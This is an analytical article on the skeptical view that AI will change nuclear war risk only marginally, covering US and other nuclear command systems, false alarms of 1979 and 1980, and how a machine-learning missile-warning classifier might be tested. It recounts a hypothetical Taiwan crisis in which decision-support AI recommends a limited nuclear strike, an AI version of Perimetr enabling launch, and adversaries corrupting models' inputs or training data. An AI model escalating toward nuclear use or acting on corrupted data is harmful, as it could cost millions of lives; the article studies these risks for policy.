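# The skeptical view that AI will change nuclear war risk only marginally

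## How nuclear forces are commanded and where software already sits

The skeptical view holds that artificial intelligence (AI) will change the probability of nuclear war only slightly. Its proponents argue that nuclear organisations are cautious and their equipment old, that rules keep the launch decision with people, and that doctrine, politics and the make-up of nuclear forces matter far more than software. Critics worry that AI could rush or mislead decision-makers, or expose weapons that a state counts on to survive an attack. Both sides make assumptions about how an order to use nuclear weapons comes about and how much of that process computers already handle.

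### Nuclear command, control and communications

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack, support decisions about using nuclear weapons, and carry orders to nuclear forces. The United States publishes more about its NC3 than other nuclear-armed states do. Its system includes satellites, radars, command posts on the ground and in aircraft, radio links, and receiving terminals in missile silos, submarines and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate of 250 separate systems. A primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, repeats a common description of US NC3 as a "patchwork" that grew over decades without a single design (Cortino and Murphy, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*,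 2026).

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a periodic statement of American nuclear policy, lists five essential functions:

- detection, warning and attack characterisation, which means noticing a launch and working out what it is and where it is going;
- adaptive nuclear planning, or changing the prepared strike options to fit a crisis;
- decision-making conferencing, which connects the president with advisers and commanders;
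- receiving and executing presidential orders;
- enabling the management and direction of forces.

Software could be used in any of these functions, so a claim about "AI in nuclear command" is vague unless it specifies which one. The same document lists "advanced decision support technology" among the planned improvements to NC3. Decision support is software that selects, summarises or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. The phrase does not specify how much of that technology would be AI.

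Other countries do these jobs differently. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes large, ageing networks in the United States and Russia, each under a single decision-maker; a much simpler system in China; and more centralised systems in India and Pakistan, where bodies led by the prime minister hold authority. The American case shows what kinds of work NC3 involves, but it is a poor guide to how much time a leader in Islamabad or Beijing would have or how many checks they would face.

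### The always/never rule

American NC3 has to meet two demands, together known as the "always/never" rule. *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists (Hays, 2026), calls them positive control, the assurance that nuclear weapons can always be used exactly as ordered, and negative control, the assurance that they can never be used without the president's authorisation. The rules, tests and certification that keep the weapons safe, secure and under control are called nuclear surety.

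The two demands conflict. A lock that opens only with a code stops a rogue crew, but it also stops a loyal crew that never receives the code. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) observes that each nuclear-armed state has struck a slightly different balance, which has also shifted over time. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), a June 2020 instruction from Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, provides for measuring part of the "always" side, namely the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every action needed to carry it out. A better communications network could raise that probability without making an unauthorised launch any less likely. Anyone who argues that AI makes nuclear command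 "more reliable" therefore has to specify whether they mean that valid orders are more likely to be carried out or that unauthorised launches are less likely.

"Positive control" also has looser meanings. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* uses the phrase for control in general, describing weapons that are safe, secure and "under positive control". Elsewhere it means that a person must act before a nuclear order is given or carried out. Positive human action is the clearer name for that requirement, and Congress used nearly those words, "positive human actions", in a policy statement on AI in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The distinction matters because a fully automatic launcher that fired whenever the president's code arrived could meet the strict test of positive control while leaving out the human action.

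### From a warning to a launch

According to Hays, the United States would have 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an intercontinental missile attack, but only minutes' warning of some missiles fired from submarines or from within the region.

Infrared satellites are the first to detect a missile launch, picking up the heat of the engines within minutes of liftoff. Software then identifies the launch and estimates the missile's trajectory. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes this software as rule-based. It applies fixed instructions and passes the result to human operators, who have to judge whether the detection is valid.

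Once the missile is coasting through the middle of its flight, radars on the ground track it. The main American warning radars are in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom. They provide a check on the satellite's report, because satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so a single fault is unlikely to affect both. Specialists call this use of two independent kinds of sensor "dual phenomenology". Computers combine the tracks and display them. Under the procedure in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its public handbook on nuclear matters, staff must then confirm the displayed information in voice conferences with the sensor sites. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, must assess how likely it is that North America is under attack, using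 the sensor data and their own judgment of whether the data can be trusted.

A series of conferences follows, each with more senior people on the line. In the first, officers examine the warning data. If the evidence grows stronger, they convene a missile attack conference, which brings in the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Secure networks carry the voices and data, and scripts set the order of business, but officers decide whether the evidence justifies moving to the next stage.

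Only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment, and the president proves his identity with codes on a card he keeps near him. He then chooses among options that planners drafted beforehand or adapted during the crisis. No machine makes this choice, but sensors, software and staff have already filtered the information he sees about the attack, and planners have already narrowed his options. AI could affect the outcome by changing that information or those options, even if the president still made the decision himself.

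The command centre in the Pentagon, working with Strategic Command, turns the president's choice into an emergency action message, a short order to the forces. Staff must format and authenticate the message, and machines then encrypt it and send it by several routes at once, including satellite links, ordinary radio, and very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater and so reaches submerged submarines. If the launch centres on the ground are out of action, a crew aboard an E-6B aircraft can launch the land-based missiles.

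At the end of the chain of command, a launch crew checks the message against sealed codes, and two people must confirm it and act on it independently. Most American weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. U.S. Air Force doctrine counts these locks, personnel monitoring and the two-person concept among its measures against unauthorised use. An article in War on the Rocks explains that the authority to use nuclear weapons sits high up while the physical ability to fire them sits much lower down, so the two-person rule divides that ability to prevent anyone at the bottom from acting alone. Unlike missiles, bombers can turn back after take-off.

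People act at every stage of this sequence. The operators, the NORAD commander, the conference participants and the president can all question whether an attack is happening, while the launch crew checks whether the order is genuine. If the president orders a launch because of a false warning, the order is still authentic and the crew has no reason to refuse it. Requiring a person to turn the key therefore gives strong protection against a rogue launch but rather little against a mistaken one.

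### When to respond

The president also faces a question of timing, and the vocabulary for it recurs throughout the argument about AI.

Second strike is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea are the nuclear forces most likely to survive such an attack, but they are hard to reach with orders.

A counterforce attack targets the other side's nuclear forces, including missile silos, bomber bases and submarine bases. A state that launches one hopes to destroy enough weapons to limit the retaliation.

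Launch under attack means firing nuclear weapons after warning of an attack but before the attack destroys them. Usage varies. Hays uses the term only for a launch after the first detonations, and calls a launch based on confirmed warning alone "launch on tactical warning".

The United States does not disclose whether it would launch on warning, launch after the first detonations or ride out the whole attack, and Hays writes that its plans contain elements of all three. The choice affects how much damage bad software could do. A government that trusts its second strike can wait out a doubtful warning, but one that expects a counterforce attack to disarm it has a reason to fire early. It then depends heavily on the satellites, radars and programs that produced the warning.

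### Automation before AI

Computers have been part of this work since the 1950s. The United States began the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) early in that decade to defend against Soviet bombers. According to Cortino and Murphy, SAGE used one of the first computer networks to connect the centres that controlled anti-aircraft missiles and fighters. When the Soviet Union developed a missile that could reach the United States in under thirty minutes, the Air Force built the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), with large radars in Alaska, Greenland and England. Cortino and Murphy date its completion to 1961 and Hays to 1967. The first Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites added infrared detection from space by 1970. In 2011 the United States began to deploy their replacement, the Space-Based Infrared System.

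These machines produced false warnings of a Soviet attack in 1979, because of a training tape at NORAD, and in 1980, because of a failed computer chip. Both warnings led American forces to raise their alert level. In 1979, officers held a threat assessment conference but did not go on to a missile attack conference. Afterwards, the Department of Defense issued guidance on using two independent sources that rely on different physical principles.

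This history gives the skeptical view some support. Nuclear organisations adopted two generations of warning computers without letting them decide whether to launch, and when the computers failed, people caught the error. But two false alarms are a small sample, and the officers involved knew that their equipment could fail in fairly ordinary ways, such as someone loading the wrong tape or a chip going bad. The events of 1979 and 1980 offer little evidence about whether those officers would be as quick to doubt a system that usually outperformed them.

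### What "AI" covers

Much confusion comes from the word "AI." Mishra and Reiner write that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades, and they count rule-based missile warning as AI. On that definition, skeptics can cite a long and mostly reassuring record. The record is much shorter if "AI" means the systems that have drawn attention in recent years.

Automation in the older sense carries out a task by following fixed rules, without a person doing each step. The same input always produces the same output, so engineers can read the rules and test them case by case. The launch-detection software used with the warning satellites is the standard example in NC3.

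Machine learning is software whose behaviour is fitted to data rather than written as rules. One modest use is predicting from past records which equipment will fail next, so that technicians can repair it first. A more consequential use is combining sensor data. Mishra and Reiner cite a NORAD tool called Pathfinder, which merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, previously held in separate systems. They also note that narrow AI often needs retraining when its environment changes. This is a difficulty for nuclear warning because nobody has data from a real large-scale nuclear attack, so developers would have to rely on tests, exercises and simulations.

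A language model is a machine-learning system that is trained on very large amounts of text and writes text in response to requests. In NC3 it might summarise many intelligence reports for an officer about to join a threat conference. Its errors would differ from a failed chip's, because a summary can read well and still leave out the one report that cast doubt on the rest. Saltini and colleagues report that American nuclear-weapons laboratories already work with such models, though for research and risk evaluation rather than for command.

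An agent is software, now often built around a language model, that plans a series of steps and uses other programs to carry them out, without waiting for a request each time. Agents could plausibly be used in adaptive nuclear planning. Mishra and Reiner expect systems made of several agents to generate and evaluate multiple courses of action in seconds. Military planners could still decide which options reached the president, but they would be choosing from a set the software had drawn up, probably with less time to ask what was missing.

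Saltini and colleagues describe warning, decision support and targeting as a continuous cycle in which the output of one feeds the next. A useful tool can therefore help at several stages, but errors can spread from one stage to another. Linking the stages could also weaken the check that dual phenomenology provides. If one machine-learning system merges the satellite and radar data before anyone looks at them, the officers in the conference may believe they have two independent confirmations when both have passed through the same model.

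## What the claim of a marginal effect says, and who holds it

The claim that AI will barely change the risk of nuclear war has three versions, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. Several writers whom skeptics cite accept the most modest version but reject the most ambitious one.

### Three claims of different size

The narrow claim is that no state will let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a launch, citing the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. That consensus is about what states should do, while the narrow claim predicts what all nine nuclear-armed states will do and would be false if even one let AI make the decision.

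The middle claim is that AI used anywhere in NC3 will only slightly change the risk of nuclear war. This claim covers missile warning, planning, threat conferences, message traffic and maintenance, as well as the launch decision.

The broad claim is that all uses of AI combined will have a small net effect on the risk of nuclear war. It also covers developments outside nuclear command, including conventional weapons, the search for hidden missiles, cyberattacks, propaganda and the rivalry between governments over AI.

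The narrow claim can be true while the middle claim is false, because a person can make the decision on bad information. Scientific advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, worried that keeping a human in the loop might be necessary but insufficient if AI made the information reaching that human less reliable. NTI (2025) later interviewed 32 experts on the subject. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two nuclear policy specialists, likewise treats the American and Chinese agreement on launch decisions as only a starting point.

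In *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, Johnson (2022) imagines a crisis over Taiwan in which neither side uses fully autonomous weapons, but each has a decision-support system. A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel. As tension rises, the American system interprets Chinese military activity as a major threat and recommends a show of force. The Chinese system interprets American communications traffic as a sign of attack and advises striking first with conventional weapons. The American system then recommends a limited nuclear strike. Leaders remain in charge throughout, and millions of people die within hours. A fictional example cannot show that such a crisis is likely, but it does show that human control of the launch does not guarantee a low risk from AI.

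The middle claim does not entail the broad one either. A state could keep all machine learning out of its own NC3 and still fear that a rival's AI had found its missile launchers. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warns that fear of falling behind in AI may push a state towards launch on warning or launch under attack, and that AI-enabled conventional weapons could target NC3. In both cases the added danger would begin outside NC3.

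The narrow claim could also be false while the other is true. Austin Long, a nuclear fellow at MIT and a former official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, discusses the Soviet system Perimetr in a paper for a February 2026 roundtable, printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Perimetr was semi-automated. Once leaders had activated it and certain conditions held, it would enable a launch without further action from them. Long thinks an AI version might attract a leader who feared being killed in a first strike and trusted no successor. Building one would make the narrow claim false. But if it worked as designed, it would act only after a nuclear attack, so it would add more to the destruction in a nuclear war than to the chance of one starting, though a malfunction in peacetime could start one.

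### Four premises and a missing fifth

The skeptical argument rests on four premises:

1. Nuclear organisations adopt new technology slowly.
2. Their equipment is old, which holds back even those that want to change.
3. Laws, policies and procedures keep people in charge of the launch decision.
4. Other causes of nuclear war, such as doctrine, political conflict and the make-up of nuclear forces, are much larger.

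Slow adoption and old equipment support the middle claim only while they last. If caution keeps a risky tool out of NC3 for fifteen years, it reduces the risk only during those years. Human control of the launch directly supports the narrow claim, but it supports the middle claim only if we also assume that people will catch the software's mistakes, often within a few minutes.

The premise about other causes is harder to assess, because AI and those causes may not be separate. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article on how policymakers should weigh costs and benefits, states as a principle that nobody can assess AI in nuclear command apart from a country's nuclear posture, which includes its forces, command arrangements, doctrine and priorities. This gives the skeptic some support, since it makes posture central. But it also undermines any simple ranking of causes,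 because the danger from a faulty warning program depends on whether a government plans to fire before incoming missiles land.

Even if all four premises are true, the broad claim does not follow. Slow procurement, old equipment and launch rules are features of nuclear organisations, and they do not restrain an air force that uses AI to find targets in a conventional war. The broad claim needs a fifth, usually unstated premise that AI affects the risk of nuclear war mainly through NC3.

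Researchers who survey the subject do not generally assume this. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) divides it into early warning and command, nuclear delivery vehicles, and non-nuclear autonomous systems. An overview from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also uses three categories, including NC3 and the structure of the nuclear balance (CNAS, 2025). These categories do not measure how much each area matters, so a skeptic could still be right that the effects outside NC3 are small. But showing this would take evidence about submarines, mobile missiles and conventional war, and the age of the computers in a launch centre has no bearing on those.

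A skeptic might reply that the fourth premise already covers the gap, because if politics and doctrine outweigh everything AI does, it hardly matters where AI has its effects. This reply works only if the skeptic first counts AI's influence on politics and doctrine as part of AI's effect. For example, when a government adopts launch under attack because it fears a rival's AI, the resulting risk comes from both doctrine and AI.

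### What counts as "marginal"

"Marginal" can mean small compared with other dangers or small in itself. The premise that nuclear war has larger causes supports only the first meaning. An article in War on the Rocks proposes an absolute test, borrowed from the regulation of civil nuclear power. Governments would estimate the likelihood of an accidental launch for a particular combination of AI and other systems, and keep it securely below an acceptable threshold. Under that test, a larger danger elsewhere would not excuse the risk from AI, just as a regulator would not approve a faulty valve in a power station because earthquakes are a bigger threat. The likelihood is hard to estimate because there is no record of accidental nuclear wars from which to calculate it.

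The claim is also ambiguous about whether it means AI's gross effect, which counts only the risk AI adds, or its net effect, which subtracts the risk AI removes. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), a study for the U.S. State Department, concludes that AI in nuclear operations and in wider military use could raise or lower nuclear risk. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Geist and Lohn (2018) suggest that more reliable early warning would make a mistaken launch less likely, but that a government that trusted its ability to predict escalation might also take more risks.

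The broad claim is about the net effect, which can be small even when AI has large effects that offset each other. Suppose AI removed a lot of risk by improving missile warning and added about as much by making submarines easier to find. The net change would be close to zero, but governments would still have good reason to keep the better warning and limit the submarine-hunting. Many advocates of AI do not hold the skeptical view, because they expect AI to bring crucial benefits. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, for example, urges the Pentagon to use language models to understand how conflicts escalate. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit a 2024 assessment in which they found both opportunities and risks.

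Whether the effect is marginal also depends on the period considered, because an increase too small to notice in one year can add up over several decades. But the increase may not last. Participants in the workshops behind Geist and Lohn's paper agreed that the riskiest time comes just after AI makes a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. The roundtable *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also allows that the relationship between AI and stability may change as people gain experience. A temporary increase supports the skeptical view if AI is introduced into nuclear affairs once and then changes little, but much less if new capabilities keep arriving and each brings its own period of mistakes.

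### An illustration with invented numbers

These figures are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose the baseline risk (the probability of nuclear war if AI played no further part) is 1% a year, and a tenth of it, or 0.1 percentage points, comes from false warning. Suppose also that each year's risk is independent of the others. If the annual risk is *p*, the probability of at least one nuclear war in 30 years is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰.

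| Case | Risk per year | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0% | 26.0% |
| AI doubles the false-warning risk | 1.1% | 28.2% |
| AI doubles it for the first five years only | 1.1%, then 1.0% | 26.4% |
| Politics raises the whole risk by half | 1.5% | 36.5% |
| Politics raises the whole risk by half and AI doubles the false-warning part | 1.65% | 39.3% |

If AI doubles the false-warning risk, which makes up a tenth of the baseline total, the annual risk of nuclear war rises by a tenth. A skeptic can fairly call that increase small. Over 30 years, though, it adds 2.2 percentage points to the cumulative risk, or about one chance in 45. If a nuclear war killed 100 million people, that would mean 2.2 million additional expected deaths. Few governments would call a technology with that effect marginal if they judged it on its own.

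The political case supports the skeptic's ranking. Worse relations between nuclear-armed states add 10.4 points over 30 years, nearly five times as much as AI does. To match that, AI would have to multiply the false-warning risk by six. If a government could address only one of the two problems, and both cost the same, it should work on relations. This doesn't mean it should ignore the warning software, which may be far cheaper to fix than a hostile relationship.

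The ranking also depends heavily on the assumption that false warning accounts for a tenth of the baseline risk. If it accounted for half, doubling the risk from false warning would raise the annual risk to 1.5%, as much as the political deterioration does. The skeptical conclusion therefore depends on how much of today's risk comes from false warning, and there is no agreed estimate.

When politics and AI both get worse, AI adds 2.8 points instead of 2.2, because the political deterioration has already raised the false-warning risk that AI doubles. The size of this interaction comes from the invented numbers, but its direction is plausible because officers are more likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis. The example also leaves out every effect of AI outside the warning system. If AI caused part of the political deterioration, some of those 10.4 points should be attributed to AI.

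### Who holds which claim

Singer (2026) argues for the narrow claim in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an essay that appeared in the online publication AI Frontiers in June 2026. Peter W. Singer, who is not the philosopher Peter Singer, writes on war and technology and works at the think tank New America. He argues that political leaders, elected or authoritarian, will not hand over the most important decision of their lives to a machine. He adds that an adversary could manipulate the data going into it, and that developers have no nuclear wars to train it on.

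Singer goes beyond the narrow claim and considers it most unlikely that a leader weighing a nuclear strike would even consult an AI. His argument from leaders' self-confidence is weaker here, because a president can ask for advice without giving up the decision. Some participants in the RAND workshops were convinced that people would never let a computer influence decisions about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine growing comfortable with it. The split seemed to be generational. Geist and Lohn thought that once an AI had played parts of military wargames at a superhuman level, commanders would probably come to treat its suggestions as equal to a human adviser's.

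Singer is confident about the launch decision, but he rejects the broad claim. He writes that AI "is making it more likely that humans will start a nuclear war", through arms racing, miscalculation and faster weapons. The first half of his title, read alone, suggests the opposite of his position.

He comes closest to the middle claim when he says that militaries are spending billions on AI but not on integrating it into nuclear decisions. To support this, he quotes what he calls a study as saying that AI is unlikely to have a material impact on nuclear command and control. The quotation almost exactly matches a sentence in the 2022 article that contains the Taiwan story, by James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen. That article is a commentary, and the sentence is Johnson's judgment rather than a research finding.

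Singer also omits the qualification that opens Johnson's sentence, "Compared to intelligence and early-warning systems". Johnson was saying that AI would matter less in command and control than in warning and intelligence. Warning is part of NC3, and it is where the middle claim is most open to challenge. Johnson also calls the consensus against delegating launch decisions "fragile", and doubts whether it will survive the temptation to move first. He thinks AI in isolation is unlikely to transform strategy, but worries that it will reinforce the destabilising effects of other advanced weapons by speeding up war and leaving less time to decide.

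Long's paper contains the skeptics' most useful argument about warning itself. AI could combine satellite and radar data with records of past launches and intelligence on an adversary's readiness. Long accepts that this might produce a false alarm, but judges the risk "likely modest" compared with that of the existing semi-automated assessment. This is the right comparison, because the alternative to AI is the kind of system that produced the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and critics expect too much of AI when they compare it with perfect warning.

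He gives no false-alarm rate for either system, so his claim remains a judgment. It also leaves open when the errors would occur. A program that takes an adversary's readiness into account will be more likely to classify an ambiguous signal as an attack when that adversary's forces are on alert. This is statistically sensible and could reduce false alarms overall, but it could also concentrate the remaining ones in crises, when leaders are most inclined to believe them and have the least time to check.

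Long also does not extend his judgment to the whole of NC3. He places maintenance and logistics at the low-risk end of a spectrum, with planning not far away. Aids to presidential decisions become riskier in steps, from the binder of reference material that American presidents already have, to the same pages on a tablet, to a system that guesses what the president wants to know, to one that recommends courses of action. Near the high-risk end he puts an AI that reassigns missiles to targets during a war, even with presidential authorisation, and beyond that, decisions by AI alone. According to the Federation of American Scientists, participants at the roundtable similarly thought that research uses might carry less risk, while decision support could carry extreme risk. Ranking the uses this way is inconsistent with claiming that AI will make little difference wherever it is used in NC3.

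The 2018 RAND paper contains the closest match to the broad claim, though it does not name anyone who held that view. Geist and Lohn drew on three workshops held in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants from nuclear security, AI research, government and industry. The participants considered what AI might do by 2040, and Geist and Lohn sorted their opinions into three groups. "Alarmists" believed that AI would make existing forces vulnerable or otherwise upset the nuclear balance. "Subversionists" focused on an adversary's ability to deceive or corrupt an AI, which could be stabilising or destabilising. "Complacents" expected AI to leave the status quo largely unchanged, apart from some gains in efficiency and transparency.

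Despite their name, the Complacents in the paper had a technical argument. They doubted that AI could do the things that would upset the nuclear balance. They thought it would never gather enough data to track an adversary's launchers, or reliably tell real ones from decoys. They also thought that a machine could interpret the signs of nuclear escalation better than people only if it were better at thinking in general. Geist and Lohn call this a common view and suspect that their workshops under-represented it, because the AI engineers who attended were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues. The participants overall agreed that AI had significant potential to undermine nuclear stability by 2040. Geist and Lohn were also worried, and wrote in *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018) that the gravest threat from AI may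 involve nuclear stability.

The complacent argument differs from the four premises. Complacents expected AI to fail at the dangerous tasks, whereas skeptics who rely on cautious institutions can grant that AI will be very capable and argue that nuclear organisations will limit its use. The complacent argument also applies outside NC3, because an AI that cannot find missile launchers does not threaten any country's second strike. It weakens as AI improves, while the argument from institutions can still hold, though only for the institutions it describes.

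## Why nuclear organisations are slow to accept new software

Skeptics expect nuclear organisations to adopt new technology slowly, mostly because of incentives. A colonel might have to decide, for example, whether a warning centre should use a new program. If the program works, crews get their information perhaps a minute sooner and few people outside the building notice, but if it fails at the wrong moment, it could help start a nuclear war. The crews also already know the faults of the older system, so rejecting the new program is the easy choice, however well it does in a demonstration.

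Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green wrote in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that "risk-averse government bureaucracies" were unlikely to lead the way in adopting machine learning, especially for nuclear operations. Horowitz, who ran a Pentagon office on emerging capabilities from 2022 to 2024, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that militaries are reluctant because they want their systems to work. He adds that leaders want to control any escalation themselves, so they have little reason to let an algorithm limit their choices.

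Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), which Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green cite, gives the premise a theoretical basis. It treats armed forces as large organisations that try to reduce uncertainty. New methods increase uncertainty, so armed forces seldom change much on their own. But Posen also found that civilian leaders sometimes forced change on the military, usually because they feared a war.

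### What learned software has to prove

Nuclear surety depends on showing in advance how equipment will behave. Engineers can do that for rule-based software by reading the rules. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* why this doesn't work for advanced machine learning. Training produces a vast set of numbers that people generally cannot turn into readable rules. A program might be right 9,999 times in 10,000 without its builders knowing what would trigger the one error.

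Even ordinary software can fail unexpectedly. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green recall that in 2007 a software fault made eight F-22 fighters lose navigation and some communications when they crossed the international date line. The space shuttle's programmers eliminated almost all errors, but they had about 500,000 lines of code to check, while the F-35 fighter has more than 20 million. Machine learning adds further problems, because an adversary can design inputs that cause a model to make errors with high confidence, or corrupt its training data. According to Horowitz, the fear that nobody can fully validate such systems is a key obstacle to AI throughout the American military, including its nuclear forces.

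Nuclear organisations also designed many of their safeguards for people. The two-person rule works because two officers are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. Two copies of one model would fail on the same input, and two different models might too if they were trained on the same simulations.

Personnel screening is just as hard to transfer to software. Under the Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program, anyone with nuclear duties must qualify and then stay under continuous evaluation. Lin lists grounds for removal that include financial trouble, drug use, criminal conduct and misuse of computer systems, but software has no finances or personal habits to investigate. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, wants the program to expand as AI spreads into nuclear command. He is concerned partly about the operators,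 because there are many reported cases of people changing their behaviour after interacting with AI systems.

Lin sees an opportunity for AI in the same program, because continuous evaluation produces more information than reviewers can easily read, and AI could flag items for them to examine. The nuclear enterprise could therefore first use machine learning in personnel work, where a mistake might lead to someone losing a certification but would not cause a false warning of attack.

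### A missile-warning classifier under test

Suppose a contractor offers NORAD a machine-learning classifier that uses infrared satellite data to estimate the probability that North America is under missile attack. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* calls for a standard way to assess such tools, which suggests that the Pentagon did not have one. But the tests the memo proposes, together with Lin's criteria, give a fair idea of what reviewers would ask.

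Nuclear organisations would first examine the classifier's training data. Satellites have recorded many space launches and missile tests, so the classifier could learn from real examples what a rocket looks like. For a large nuclear attack it would have only simulations, and Horowitz thinks this makes a hidden flaw more likely. The classifier would learn what the simulations' designers expect an enemy to do.

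The problem gets worse if NORAD wants warning before any missile leaves the ground. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green write that there is "zero actual data" on what reliably indicates an imminent pre-emptive nuclear attack. A country preparing to strike first might also look much like one preparing to launch under attack because it fears being struck.

Next, reviewers would want the classifier's performance measured. Suppose they require it to miss no more than one attack in 1,000. If a program passes *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So the classifier would need to detect about 3,000 simulated attacks without a miss. A computer could run those trials fairly quickly, but the result would apply only to attacks like the simulated ones.

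False alarms are easier to study with real data, but there isn't enough of it. If reviewers wanted fewer than one false alarm a century, testers would need, by the same arithmetic, about 300 years of operation without one. Even if they could run the classifier on every recording since the first infrared warning satellites, about 56 years' worth, without a false alarm, they could conclude only that it would produce fewer than about one every 19 years. In practice they would have less usable data, because they could not fairly test the classifier on the recordings that trained it, and few of the recordings would come from a serious crisis.

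The software now in use could not pass that statistical test either, but engineers can read its rules and it is already in service. A skeptic can therefore reasonably expect it to stay in use even if the new software is somewhat better.

The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends testing the AI system against simulated enemy attacks and with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Participants at the organisation's roundtable also wanted people and AI to be tested together, since a model can be very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others.

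The display would also affect how readily operators defer to the software. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missile launches that had not happened, and its screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike" at the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov. He judged that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green suggest that operators would be less likely to defer to a display showing only that the sensor had detected a flash, although operators would need time to interpret it. A classifier that presents a conclusion instead of the sensor reading makes operators more likely to defer.

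Lin has a more basic objection. He thinks an AI that combined all the warning sensors would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 training tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the data a real attack would produce. Someone had to look beyond the sensors to recognise the error. This argument is strong if the program receives only sensor data, but weaker if it also receives the exercise schedule or information about whether Soviet forces are on alert. However, designers would have to think of every such clue beforehand.

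### Where the classifier would stall

Lin's article weighs costs and benefits without being for or against AI in general. He puts giving AI the launch decision, which he calls absurd, at one extreme, and the auto-complete in an officer's word processor, which worries nobody, at the other. Most serious proposals lie in between, and he lists six conditions that make such uses of AI less risky. He does not combine the conditions into a score, because they measure different things, but a use that meets more of them is more likely to make sense. Here they are applied to the imaginary classifier and, for comparison, to software that predicts which missile parts will fail.

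| Condition that lowers risk | Predicting failed parts | Missile-warning classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost little | Usually | No |
| Companies already build something similar | Yes | Only in part, such as image recognition |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Minutes at most |
| Reviewers can check the output against the truth | Yes, by inspecting the part | For single launches, but not for a large attack |
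| The rest of the system works without it | Yes | Yes, if the older software keeps running |
| Something independent can limit the damage from a failure | Yes, ordinary inspections | Yes, if the radar check stays separate |

The classifier would probably not get past the requirement to check its output against the truth, and more money would not help much. It could still run alongside the existing software as a source of advice that officers were free to ignore.

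That outcome only partly supports the skeptic. The Federation of American Scientists memo reports that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, so caution has not kept AI out of warning altogether. Advice can also gain authority without anyone deciding that it should. If the classifier had been right for five years, officers would find it hard to ignore. The roundtable report recommends that agencies require new tests and authorisation before anyone uses a support tool for a more sensitive job.

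Lin's view of arms control makes it more important that nuclear organisations stay cautious. He thinks states could not verify an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command, because inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing unless they see the code it is running. A state can still restrain itself, however. If he is right, each nuclear organisation's own caution is one of the main protections against a bad use of AI.

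### Caution depends on confidence in a second strike

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green doubt that this reluctance is equally strong everywhere. Automation offers speed and endurance but brings some risk of accident. A state that is confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack can wait, so it gains little from automation. A state that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes has much more to gain, and might automate its warning system to respond faster, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles that can stay out longer, or automate parts of the launch procedure.

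Suppose a government expects harm *F* from acting on a false warning and harm *M* from ignoring a real one. To minimise expected harm, it should act only when the probability of a real attack exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If its submarines are safe at sea, *F* might be ten times *M*, and the threshold would be about 91%. If a first strike would disarm it, *M* might be three times *F*, and the threshold would fall to 25%. The numbers are invented, but two equally careful governments could easily want very different trade-offs between false alarms and missed attacks from the same classifier.

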